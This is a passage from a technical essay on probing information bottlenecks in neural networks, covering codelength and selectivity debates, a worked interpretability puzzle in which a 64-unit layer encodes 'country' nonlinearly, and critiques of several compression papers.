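Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and KL measures in bits how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. Training under this loss also prunes the probe. On ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to layers of 33 and 49 units for the real part-of-speech task, and 214 and 137 for the control task. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training.

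On that same layer, accuracy was misleading. It was higher for the control task (96.3%) than for the real task (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online codelength was shorter for the real task (173,000 bits) than for the control task (302,000 bits), as expected. Codelength gave this expected order for all ten probe designs, and accuracy for only two.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to a model that forecasts time series. It reports the fraction of bits saved, $1 - L/L_{\text{uniform}}$, where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the number of bits needed without compression. In the invented example, this fraction is 0.76 for the wide layer and 0.48 for the code. When Pagani and colleagues probed for the frequency of a sine wave, the fraction was close to 1 in all four decoder blocks and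 lower at the output layer. With random labels, it was zero or negative. Their probes were linear, so the drop at the output layer could reflect either a loss of information about the frequency or a change in how it is encoded.

Measuring codelength doesn't remove the need for a ladder of probes. A linear probe for country on the four-point code would need at least about one bit per label, however many labels Alice sent. Codelength also depends on the order of the examples and the training method, so it should be averaged over several random orders.

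### How strong a probe should be

Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to find out what a simple classifier could use. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation has lost no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success then reflects the probe as much as the representation. They recommend judging probes by selectivity as well as accuracy, which usually favours small or linear ones.

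Pimentel and colleagues argue the opposite, that one should always use the best-performing probe, because the lower bound on Shannon information described earlier gets tighter as the probe's log loss falls. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, a linear probe with a log loss of 0.98 bits shows that the code contains at least 0.02 bits of information about the label, while an MLP with a log loss of 0.30 bits shows that it contains at least 0.70. Both bounds are correct, but treating the first as an estimate would badly understate what the code contains. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of various sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They consider it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, since the two don't differ in terms of information.

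They also object to selectivity itself, because memory is part of knowing a language and selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. It does so because the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label. For their own baseline, they remove something specific from the representation and measure the difference in information. For English parts of speech, the fixed word vector left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's left 0.23, so context added 0.16 bits out of 3.61.

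The two sides are answering different questions about a bottleneck. The strongest probe gives the best evidence of whether the bottleneck destroyed the information, because that question covers all possible readers. Whether a single unit in the next layer could use the concept depends only on what a linear reader can extract, so a strong probe gives the wrong answer to that question. Both sides concede much of this. Hewitt and Liang found that MLPs were more accurate than simpler probes at linking words to their grammatical heads, and they accept that some of that information may need a nonlinear probe. Pimentel and colleagues say that ease of extraction deserves its own rigorous definition.

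Memorisation is still a point of disagreement, and the train/test split can help. Suppose an MLP probe reads country from a code by recognising "Peru", "Kenya" and every other name in the training data. The code has kept information that identifies those countries, but the encoder may not have a general format for "country". Putting some country names only in the test data separates the two cases, because a probe that has only memorised the training names won't recognise new ones. Causal tests are needed to show whether the network itself uses what the probe found.

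### From scores to causes

The table lists common patterns, using invented AUCs. In these examples, probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.5, and the test set is large enough for differences of 0.05 to be meaningful. "Nonlinear" means the best MLP or quadratic probe trained on the code, without the network's decoder.

| Before, linear | Code, linear | Code, nonlinear | Reconstruction, linear | Likely cause | Next check |
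|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | The format changed, as in a magnitude or XOR code | Fit linear probes within subgroups; run a control task on the nonlinear probe |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97, affine decoder | A badly fitted linear probe, since an affine decoder can't restore a linear format | Standardise, weaken the penalty, and look for another route around the code |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.97 | An MLP that fails only for want of data or training, if the decoder sees nothing but the code | Plot its learning curve; add examples; rule out skip connections |
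| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.51 | The decoder dropped the concept or left it in a nonlinear format | Put a nonlinear probe on the reconstruction |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Loss, or a format that none of these probes can read | Add data and width; train the rest of the network on the label |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Interference from other features, or a partly linear format | Try sparse decoding; test on new combinations of features |
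| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Partial loss | Check that every learning curve has levelled off |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | An overfitted MLP | Restart it from the linear solution and stop early |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 | A concept that was already nonlinear before the bottleneck | Put a nonlinear probe on the earlier layer |
| Any | 0.30 | Any | Any | Near-copies with opposite labels on both sides of the split, or a different mix of examples in the test data | Split by group and compare the mixes |

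## A worked case: one concept in a 64-unit layer

The first pattern in that table appears almost exactly in the text classifier behind BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026). BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, told entrants that the network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text. After one layer, seven of these each have a single direction and one does not. Entrants had to find the exception and describe its geometry, and about 150 submissions were correct.

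The exception is the concept "country", which is whether the text mentions a country. Three entrants who posted their solutions on a web forum describe its geometry differently, although their measurements agree much more closely than their descriptions. The magnitude solver describes country as lying along a single axis, the radius solver as lying in a plane, and the XOR solver as an XOR with food.

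### The network and its scores

The network starts with MiniLM, a pretrained sentence encoder with frozen weights, which turns each text into 384 numbers. A head of five layers with ReLUs between them turns these into eight separate probabilities, one for each feature. Besides country, the features are number, question, color, food, sentiment, person and body part. A text can have more than one feature, so "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food.

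The layer under test has 64 units, and the solvers call it hidden 2, counting from zero. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature...*, a post by another entrant, identifies it as the output of the third ReLU. The head is a plain chain of layers, so everything the later layers use about a text comes through these 64 activations. The network gets country right on 96.4% of texts, which proves without a probe that these activations contain information about country.

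The magnitude solver's linear probes had AUCs of 0.995 to 1.000 on the seven other features, and using an MLP probe instead changed each AUC by at most 0.001. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987, a probe gap of 0.5. The XOR solver fitted linear probes for country to three successive layers and got accuracies of 0.99, 0.43 and 0.96. The 0.43 was at hidden 2, where an MLP probe reached 0.96.

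The radius solver's linear probe had a similar accuracy, about 0.445, averaged over ten random seeds. Scores of 0.43 and 0.445 look too low to come from guessing, since they would be four to five standard errors below one half on 1,500 balanced texts (the number in the magnitude solver's label counts). A linear probe can score well below chance without any bug, as with the hand-built four-point code, and new seeds don't average this out if every run uses the same training texts. The AUC of 0.487 is within one standard error of chance.

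### Reading a shape from a quadratic probe

The magnitude solver first checked whether country was a combination of other labels. For example, if a text mentioned a country exactly when it mentioned either food or a person but not both, the layer wouldn't have to store country separately. The solver compared country with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of other labels. The best of these 63 combinations matched country on 51.2% of texts, no better than guessing.

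The solver next tested two simple guesses about geometry. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean activation gave 49.5% accuracy, and the solver concluded that country texts have no common center. That doesn't follow, because the test is another linear classifier, with a flat boundary halfway between the two means. It fails whenever the means coincide, even if every country text lies close to the shared mean.

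The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because country texts have shorter vectors on average. Length measures distance from zero, but the activations are not centered at zero because a ReLU's outputs are never negative.

A quadratic probe can find the relevant directions itself, and its coefficients show the shape of its boundary:

1. Subtract the mean activation and project onto a few principal components. The solver used eight, which gives only 36 squares and products.
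2. Fit a logistic regression to the coordinates, their squares and their products.
3. Build a symmetric matrix $A$. The coefficient of each square goes on the diagonal, and half the coefficient of each product goes in each of the two matching places off it.
4. Find the eigenvectors $q_i$ of $A$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The quadratic part of the score is then

$$x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

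Suppose a probe on two coordinates has the quadratic part $-5u^2 + 6uv - 5v^2$. Its matrix has $-5$ on the diagonal and $3$ off it, with eigenvalues $-2$ along $(1, 1)$ and $-8$ along $(1, -1)$. The score is highest at the center and falls four times as fast along $(1, -1)$ as along $(1, 1)$, so the boundary is an ellipse twice as long along $(1, 1)$ as along $(1, -1)$.

If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary is a closed surface such as an ellipsoid. Mixed signs give a saddle-like surface. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, with one class between them.

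For country, the probe had an AUC of 0.973, and the eigenvalues were

$$-8.47,\; -2.58,\; -0.93,\; -0.83,\; -0.52,\; -0.46,\; -0.07,\; 0.70$$

The first eigenvalue is 3.3 times the size of the second, and the squared position along its axis had an AUC of 0.944 without the other seven axes. The solver therefore concluded that country is a slab, with texts that mention a country near zero on this axis and other texts far out on either side. But the second eigenvalue is not negligible. Taken at face value, it makes the boundary an ellipse only about 1.8 times as long along the second axis as along the first.

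Ranking the axes by eigenvalue can also mislead, because an eigenvalue measures how fast the score changes per unit of distance along its axis. An axis with a small eigenvalue can still matter a lot if the texts are widely spread along it. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the variance of the activations along its axis ranks the axes more fairly.

The quadratic probe's performance also depends on the number of principal components. Its AUC was only 0.86 with two components and levelled off at 0.99 with about 12, so using just two would have underestimated how well a quadratic probe can detect country.

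The magnitude solver then compared the dominant axis with the directions of the other features' linear probes. Its cosine with the food direction was 0.874, an angle of about 29 degrees, and no other cosine exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. With no further fitting, the squared projection on the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. This was better than the dominant axis itself, probably because that axis had to lie within the span of the eight principal components.

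The four combinations of food and country occurred almost equally often (365, 368, 381 and 386 times), so a correlation between the labels can't explain the overlap. The sign of the projection gives food and its size gives country, as in the four-point code.

### A plane with a bullseye

The radius solver first looked for a small set of units. A nonlinear probe trained with a penalty for each unit it used predicted country from seven units with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a probe on all 64. A PCA plot did not help, because the other features account for much of the variance.

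The solver then trained the projection and the probe together by gradient descent. The projection is a matrix that reduces the 64 activations to $k$ numbers, and the probe is a small nonlinear network that predicts country from those numbers alone. Accuracy was 0.947 with one number and 0.973 with two, so two dimensions are enough.

Plotting a learned projection directly can distort distances, because the probe works equally well if the projection stretches or skews the plane. Here the two learned axes had different lengths and met at 61 degrees. The solver replaced them with perpendicular axes of equal length in the same plane, so that distances in the plot matched distances in the layer.

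In the corrected plot, texts that mention a country form four small clusters around a center, and the other texts lie farther out. The angle around the center predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Distance from the center predicts country with 94.8% accuracy.

The solver compares the one-dimensional result to a dartboard seen from the edge, with the bullseye in the middle of a line. But an accuracy of 0.947 would be surprisingly high for a true dartboard. If the outer texts formed a full ring with three times the radius of the inner one, about a fifth of them would land among the inner texts when projected onto a line, limiting accuracy to about 89%. The high score makes sense if the outer texts form clusters to the left and right of the center, with the rest of the ring empty. The plot fits this, since food separates left from right.

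### How the linear copy disappeared

At hidden 1, the layer before, a linear probe reads country almost perfectly. The radius solver found that the same is true at hidden 2 for activations taken just before the ReLU. Nearly all of that linear signal is in 53 of the 64 units, whose values are negative on nearly every text. A linear probe on these 53 units has an accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.476 for one on the other 11. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which removes the linear signal.

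A two-unit example shows the mechanism. Suppose that before the ReLU, the first unit is -3 for texts that mention a country and -5 for the rest. The second is $5 + x$, where $x$ is the four-point code, so its values are 8, 6, 4 and 2. A linear probe can classify the texts perfectly from the first unit alone. After the ReLU, the first unit is always 0 and the second is unchanged. Only the second unit's distance from 5 now encodes whether a text mentions a country, and a logistic probe performs at chance.

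The radial copy in the real network also existed before the ReLU. Distance from the center predicted country with 93.1% accuracy before the ReLU and 94.8% after. Since hidden 2 takes only weighted sums of hidden 1 before its ReLU, hidden 1 must already have contained both copies. The layer therefore dropped one of two existing copies rather than converting country from one format to the other. Recording the activations one step earlier would have shown no dip.

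The silent units also make the layer much narrower in practice than it looks. Nearly all the information passes through 11 units, which is consistent with the seven-unit probe and with the quadratic probe levelling off at about 12 components.

### How the next layer rebuilt it

The next layer has to turn distance back into a linear signal. The radius solver examined the 16 units in that layer that matter most for country. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a line across the plane and rises steadily on the other. The rising sides face outward in different directions, so the sum of the outputs grows with a text's distance from the center.

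If $p$ is a text's position relative to the center and the $u_i$ are directions of length 1, an idealised version of this sum is

$$S(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot p)$$

With 16 evenly spaced directions, $S$ is between 5.03 and 5.13 times the distance from the center at any angle. With only two opposite directions, $S$ is the absolute value of one coordinate. The decoder for the four-point code uses this to recover country. The real units are unevenly spaced and their lines need not pass through the center, so the network's boundary is closer to an ellipse than a circle.

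### Moving texts around the plane

A probe can find a plane that the network doesn't use, so the radius solver edited activations and observed the network's predictions. In the first edit, the solver moved activations to many positions in the plane without changing the other 62 dimensions. The network predicted "country" inside an elliptical region around the center and "no country" outside it.

The second edit moved each text towards or away from the center without changing its angle. Moving texts without a country inward flipped the network's prediction 82.1% of the time, and moving texts with a country outward flipped it 99.2% of the time. The seven other predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. Inward moves may have flipped the prediction less often because the boundary is an ellipse, so a fixed distance from the center can be inside it in one direction and outside it in another.

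To find the network's plane without a probe, the solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations. For each text, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations affects the output most. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they span had an overlap of 0.757 with the best probe's plane, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18.

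The solver calls this strong alignment, which seems overstated. The random score equals $\sqrt{2/64}$, as expected if the overlap is a root-mean-square cosine. If so, 0.757 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Part of the mismatch may come from the silent units. The next layer can have weights on them, which would appear in the gradient, but their activations hardly vary across the texts, so including them would not help a probe. Weaker probes had an overlap of only about 0.33, so a plane from a single training run is poor evidence about the network.

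The last edit moved every text to the average position in the probe's plane. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, while the other features lost at most about two points. This shows that the network has no adequate backup for country. The solver concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane, but a new probe on the other 62 dimensions would be needed to show that no copy exists there. The average position is also probably inside the bullseye, where the network answers "country" for every text.

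Blanking out the plane causes only a small loss on the other features, including food. The angle in the plane predicts food almost perfectly, yet the network can still predict food without the plane, so the layer must contain another copy of the information about food outside the plane.

### Axis, plane or XOR

Most of the disagreement between the three descriptions disappears when they are written as formulas. With $s = \pm 1$ for food and $c = 0$ or $1$ for country, the four-point code is

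$$x = s(3 - 2c) = 2s + s(1 - 2c)$$

The first form is the magnitude solver's description, in which food sets the sign and country sets the size. In the second form, $2s$ depends only on food, and $s(1 - 2c)$ is the XOR of food and country, equal to +1 when exactly one is true and -1 otherwise.

The XOR solver undid the XOR by projecting the activations onto an axis that separates country within food texts, then multiplying by the sign of food. In the four-point code, this turns 3, 1, -1 and -3 into 3, 1, 1 and 3, the same result as taking the absolute value. In the network, it raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 0.43 to 0.93. The magnitude solver found that country is not an XOR of other features. That finding is consistent with this result, because it came from comparing labels, while the XOR solver was describing a coordinate in the layer.

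Sentiment adds the second dimension. With $t = \pm 1$ for sentiment, an invented layout that resembles the radius solver's plot is

$$p = (3 - 2c)\,(s,\; t/2)$$

This gives four inner clusters at distance 1.12 from the center and four outer ones at 3.35. The first coordinate alone is the four-point code, so the magnitude and XOR descriptions also hold. A point's angle determines food and sentiment, and its distance from the center determines country.

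The number of dimensions country needs is still disputed. According to the magnitude solver, all the information about country is on the food axis. The XOR solver used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction along which swapping activations between inputs changes the output in the intended way. This search also isolated a single coordinate, and swapping it flipped the network's predictions.

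The radius solver's results favor a plane, since its error fell from 5.3% to 2.7% when it learned two dimensions instead of one. (The magnitude solver's 0.976 for the food axis is an AUC, so it can't be compared with these error rates.) The elliptical boundary is also evidence for a plane, because a network that used one axis would have two parallel walls. But few real texts seem to lie where the ellipse closes, so that part of the boundary mostly describes how the network treats activations that texts don't produce. One axis is nearly enough to predict country from real texts, but the plane better describes the function the later layers compute.

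### Was the network trained to do this?

The evidence suggests that the network did not share the axis to save space, although The magnitude solver presents it that way and says that the training was ordinary. Eight yes-or-no features need only eight directions, and even the 11 active units have room for that. The layer also contains a second copy of food, which would be unlikely if the network were short of space.

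The radius solver suspects that the designers used adversarial training, in which the network is penalised whenever a linear classifier can predict country from this layer. The silent units are consistent with this. The network could avoid the penalty by keeping every unit that carries a linear copy of country below zero, so that the ReLU deletes the copy. It is not obvious why ordinary training would put a nearly perfect copy in such units.

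A similar network from *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature...* also supports the suspicion. It had the same kind of encoder and head, but three of its 64 channels were reserved for a later experiment. After the network was trained on the eight labels alone, a linear probe on the layer detected country with an AUC of 0.9996. The reserved channels make the comparison imperfect, but the ordinary task clearly doesn't force the network to encode country nonlinearly.

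We therefore can't infer from this puzzle how often such formats arise without deliberate pressure. The network is also small, with simple features, and the three solutions are forum posts about the same trained weights. Their agreement makes the scores credible for this network, but it is not a replication on a second one.

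## How large the gap is in trained compressors

In the 64-unit puzzle network, the probe gap for country was 0.5 in AUC, the largest possible gap, but the network's designers probably trained it to hide the concept. Networks trained only to compress their input are a better guide to what an ordinary bottleneck does. Their gaps are smaller, and most of the experiments lack at least one of the scores needed to explain the gaps.

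### A satellite autoencoder

TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, measures sunlight scattered by the atmosphere over North America. For every pixel it records a spectrum, the brightness at 1,028 wavelengths in the ultraviolet and visible range. Park, Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction*, trained an autoencoder on tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. The code is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 32 numbers at each, so 4.2 million numbers become 8,192, a 514-fold compression. Reconstruction errors were one to two orders of magnitude below the signal at nearly all wavelengths. (An appendix gives the grid as 8 by 8, but that would be a 2,056-fold compression.)

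They then froze the encoder and trained probes to predict four quantities that NASA derives from TEMPO's measurements. Each probe received only the 32 numbers at one grid position. The linear probe had 33 parameters, and the MLP probe, with two hidden layers of 512 units, had about 280,000.

| Quantity | Linear $R^2$ | MLP $R^2$ | Probe gap | Share of the linear probe's error removed | Approximate AUC, linear and MLP |
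|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ozone | 0.545 | 0.811 | 0.266 | 58% | 0.85, 0.94 |
| Cloud fraction | 0.785 | 0.930 | 0.145 | 67% | 0.93, 0.98 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.122 | 0.203 | 0.081 | 9% | 0.66, 0.71 |
| Formaldehyde | 0.474 | 0.511 | 0.037 | 7% | 0.82, 0.84 |

The last column is a conversion that makes these scores easier to compare with those for country. It estimates how well each probe would tell above-median values from below-median ones. If predictions and true values are jointly normal with correlation $r = \sqrt{R^2}$, then

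$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The figures are rough because cloud fraction is far from normally distributed, but no linear probe here is close to chance, and the largest gap, for ozone, shrinks to about 0.09. Park and colleagues call the encoding "semi-linear", which seems fair for ozone and clouds. The ozone gap is uncertain because other passages of the paper give the MLP probe's $R^2$ as 0.754, which would make the $R^2$ gap 0.209.

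They probed neither the original spectra nor the reconstructed ones, so the results don't show how much of the low scores comes from lost information and how much from the format of what was kept. The MLP probe's score of 0.203 for nitrogen dioxide has at least three possible explanations. The encoder may have discarded the information, or it may have kept it in a form that this MLP can't decode. Or the original spectra may not determine the label, because NASA's calculation also uses other data, for example to correct for the path that light takes through the air. The ozone gap is also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues point out that the quantities may depend nonlinearly on the measured brightness. If so, a linear probe might do just as badly on the uncompressed spectra, in which case the bottleneck didn't cause the gap.

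The accurate reconstruction doesn't settle this. With each wavelength scaled to a variance of about 1, the final mean squared error was 0.0096, so the reconstruction's $R^2$ was about 0.99, but it could still have lost information about a gas that absorbs little light. A linear probe on the reconstructed spectra would be an easy and useful test, because this decoder is nonlinear.

Details of the probing could also have affected the scores. The probes read a single grid position, but the encoder can spread information about one place over several positions, and the decoder reads the whole grid. The probes could therefore understate how much information the code contains. The pixels came from 70 files covering one month over Los Angeles, and the paper describes an 80/20 split without any grouping by file, so leakage between neighboring pixels could have raised the MLP probe's score more than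 the linear probe's. The linear probe also used twice as many pixels as the MLP probe (140,000 versus 70,000).

The nearest thing to a control is a second autoencoder, which Park and colleagues trained to predict the four quantities from its code as well as to reconstruct the spectra. Its probe scores were almost the same as the first autoencoder's. For ozone, the linear $R^2$ was 0.521 and the MLP's was 0.815, and for nitrogen dioxide they were 0.151 and 0.227. They conclude that the difficulty lies in encoding these quantities, not in a lack of supervision. For nitrogen dioxide, a limit in the data seems at least as likely, because the MLP score rose by only about 0.02 even though the encoder received the full spectrum and was trained to keep anything that predicted the gas. The nearly unchanged linear scores are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't say whether the added prediction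 layers were linear. If they weren't, the training didn't favor a linear format.

### Two dimensions or eight

A pendulum allows a cleaner test because its state is just two numbers, its angle $\theta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on simulated videos of a pendulum. The encoder turns two successive frames, 1,568 pixels in all, into a code of two or eight numbers. They trained it to produce codes that predict the code one frame later. The network has no decoder, so there are no reconstructed images to probe.

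Their simpler probe, called a "random-feature linear probe", multiplies the code by a fixed random matrix, applies a smooth nonlinear function to get 512 features, and fits a linear regression to those features. Only the last step is linear, so the probe is a nonlinear function of the code. They report no score for a plain linear probe. Other papers also call nonlinear probes linear. For example, *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026), which studies how models that process images and text compress visual information, has a section titled "Linear Probing" in which every probe is an MLP with two hidden layers.

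The table gives the error in the pendulum's angle, in degrees, over ten training runs of the encoder.

| Code | Probe | Best run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 512 random features | 1.62 | 15.79 | 14.79 |
| 2 numbers | MLP, 2 layers of 128 | 0.28 | 13.49 | 16.14 |
| 2 numbers | MLP, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.23 | 13.44 | 16.08 |
| 8 numbers | 512 random features | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
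| 8 numbers | MLP, 2 layers of 128 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 8 numbers | MLP, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Extra width made the angle easier to read, and the best runs show that its format changed. When the code has two numbers, the lowest error is 1.62 degrees with random features and 0.28 degrees with the smaller MLP, so the code contains the angle in a form that the random features don't fit well. With eight numbers, the random features do as well as the MLPs.

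With a two-number code, the mean error levels off at about 13.4 degrees however large the MLP gets, because some runs failed badly and even an MLP with 2.1 million parameters could not recover the angle in them. In those runs the encoder had probably given similar codes to quite different angles, and so lost information about the angle. Using eight numbers prevented these failures. A tester who trained just one encoder with a two-number code could have seen either a failed run or a successful one.

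Geometry explains why two numbers make an awkward format. The angle wraps around, so the pendulum's possible states form a cylinder, with $\theta$ running around it and $\omega$ along it. The three coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \omega)$ describe the cylinder and make all three quantities linearly accessible. A two-number code has to flatten the cylinder into a ring. Martini and colleagues found that their encoder learned roughly this layout:

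$$z = (\omega + c)\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

Here $c$ is a constant that keeps the radius positive. If $c = 3$, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and $\omega$ is either 1 or -1, then the first coordinate is 4, 2, -4 or -2 and the second is always 0. Whether $\omega$ is positive depends on the distance from zero, as country does in the four-point code, so a logistic probe would be at chance. The angle is easier to recover because dividing one coordinate by the other cancels their shared factor, $\omega + c$. On an ideal ring, two linear readings followed by an arctangent would give $\theta$ exactly. A plain linear probe on the two-number code would therefore probably do much worse on velocity than on angle.

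Eight numbers are enough to hold the unflattened cylinder, but the results don't show that the encoder used them that way. Estimates of the code's intrinsic dimension stayed near two, so the extra numbers held no further state variables. The two directions of greatest variance accounted for about 90% of the total, but a plot of them did not show the ring, and Martini and colleagues say that the angle was not linearly separable there. The angle may be linearly accessible from all eight numbers together, and ordinary least squares on the saved codes would test this.

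### Cases that look like real loss

When the pendulum encoder received one frame instead of two, both probes could still read the angle but had large errors on angular velocity. A single frame doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving, so no larger probe would have helped.

Projection heads are a less clear case. Contrastive learning trains an image network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. A small network at the end, the projection head, computes the outputs that are compared during training. Researchers discard the head after training because the features just before it work much better for tasks such as classification. *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good head filters out information irrelevant to the contrastive task. If so, when a probe can read a concept before the head but not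 after it, the head may have actually removed the concept.

Their accuracy scores can't confirm this, because nearly all of them come from the features before the head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a linear classifier on those features reached 58.1% when training had used an ordinary head and 62.0% when it had used a head with few active units. An appendix on "nonlinear classifiers" gives 72.3% and 73.5%. It looks like a probe gap of more than ten points, but it probably isn't one:

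- The text says that they fine-tuned a classifier for 200 epochs, while the table's caption describes the scores as the fine-tuning accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18. If the fine-tuning changed the ResNet's own weights, the features were no longer frozen and the score is not a probe score.
- The linear classifier learned alongside the network during pretraining, whereas the nonlinear one had its own training afterwards.
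- The two tests of the sparse head used different settings, with 100 active units for the linear score and 5,000 for the nonlinear one.

In another version, Ouyang and colleagues rounded each of the head's outputs to one of about 30 levels, which also improved the features before the head. This rounding doesn't force the head to lose the class, because 256 outputs with 30 levels each can hold about 1,256 bits, and identifying one of 100 classes takes only 6.6 bits.

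They also attached a classifier after the head and found that its accuracy had little correlation with the accuracy before the head. They state that the features before the head have at most as much information about the label as those after it. This reverses the data processing inequality, because the head computes its output from the earlier features and so can't add information about the label. The usual drop in accuracy across the head could still come from lost information, a change in its format, or both. Distinguishing these would require freezing the whole network and training linear and nonlinear probes on the head's output.

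### Reading a code through a decoder

Other experiments train a powerful decoder on the code instead of a small probe. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that turn an image into a single vector, the kind search engines use to find similar pictures. For each model, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the image from the vector alone. On 900 test questions, the scores ranged from 28 to 33 out of 100, while a 2-billion-parameter model that could see the image scored 84. Replacing the vectors with zeros or with vectors from other images lowered the scores, so the decoders were using the vectors' contents.

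A low score from a decoder this strong is better evidence of loss than a failed MLP probe would be. It isn't proof, because the decoder had to learn each model's format from 738,000 training conversations and was smaller than the model that saw the image. The vectors lost much more information about written text and documents than about natural scenes, which fits a real loss of fine detail.

When the encoder also received the question, the best score rose to 66, so the size of the vector can't be the only limit. Given the question "How many boats are there?", the encoder need only store "three" instead of enough information to answer any question. But some of the gain may come from the encoder working out the answer itself, which makes the higher score a poor measure of how much of the image the vector retains.

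A much narrower code can lose surprisingly little. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (Bond, Melanlioglu and colleagues, 2026) compressed the features of VGGT, a vision model that estimates depth and camera position. Each token, roughly an image patch, has 2,048 numbers per layer, and the compressor combines several layers. The paper tested codes of 8 to 128 numbers by feeding the reconstructed features into VGGT's original output layers and comparing the results with those from the uncompressed features.

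| Numbers in the code | Relative depth error | Camera path error | Camera pose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 99.3 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 99.3 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 99.4 |

By the data processing inequality, even the 8-number codes must contain nearly everything these output layers need to estimate the camera's position. The compressor lets tokens exchange information, so this content can be spread across the codes of neighboring tokens, which together hold far more than eight numbers. The depth error is lowest for the narrowest code, which width alone can't explain and which probably reflects variation in training. Because the output layers are nonlinear, the scores don't show whether the codes hold the information in a linear format. Bond and colleagues also trained the compressor partly on how well those same layers performed, so a concept that the layers don't use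 could have disappeared without affecting any of the scores.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) stores a text by adjusting one vector until a language model can reproduce the text from it, which worked for up to 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every concept in the text is present in the vector, because it can be worked out from the reproduced words. But repeating the process from different random starting points gave vectors for the same text in completely different parts of the space. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on compressing program code, adds that a small change to one of these vectors often made the model produce an entirely different text.

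*CoRoVA* also trained an MLP to produce such vectors from ordinary text embeddings, but the MLP could only memorize a small set of examples. A probe has a different task, because it only has to get a label from the vectors. Suppose two valid vectors for one text are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. An MLP trained to minimize squared error against both will output their average, $(0, 0)$, which may decode to nonsense. A probe only has to give both vectors the same label. A linear probe with no constant can't do that here unless its output is zero, but with more dimensions it may find a direction that all the vectors for a text share. We can't tell whether such a direction exists from the fact that the text can be reproduced perfectly.

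### Compression without a narrow layer

Language models are often said to compress information in their middle layers, which sounds like a bottleneck. In Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, however, compression means a drop in entropy, and the layers all have the same width. For the tokens of one prompt, they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of dot products between activation vectors, and from them

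$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy $S$ is low when a few directions dominate the activations, which can happen without any loss of information. Suppose the activations have two directions of equal strength, so that both $p_i$ are 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the next layer shrinks one direction to a third of its size, its eigenvalue falls to a ninth, the $p_i$ become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. A linear probe can undo the shrinkage by tripling one weight, so its score won't change if it has no penalty on large weights.

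In Pythia-410M, a model that predicts the next token, Skean and colleagues found a strong dip in entropy halfway through the network, and larger Pythia models had deeper dips. BERT, which sees the whole sentence at once, kept its entropy high throughout. Yet across 32 tasks of classifying, clustering and ranking texts, middle layers were often the best, beating the final layer by 2% to 16% on average, depending on the model. Simple methods can therefore read more from the "compressed" layers than from the last one. The final layer may score lower because it has lost information or because it holds the information in a format these methods can't read. The main experiments don't separate these explanations, since they compare layers with each other rather than linear probes with nonlinear ones.

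The dip seems to come from the training task. An image model trained to predict the next patch had the same dip and also did best in its middle layers. In four image models trained without next-patch prediction, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. One of these was the masked autoencoder (He et al., 2021), which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image.

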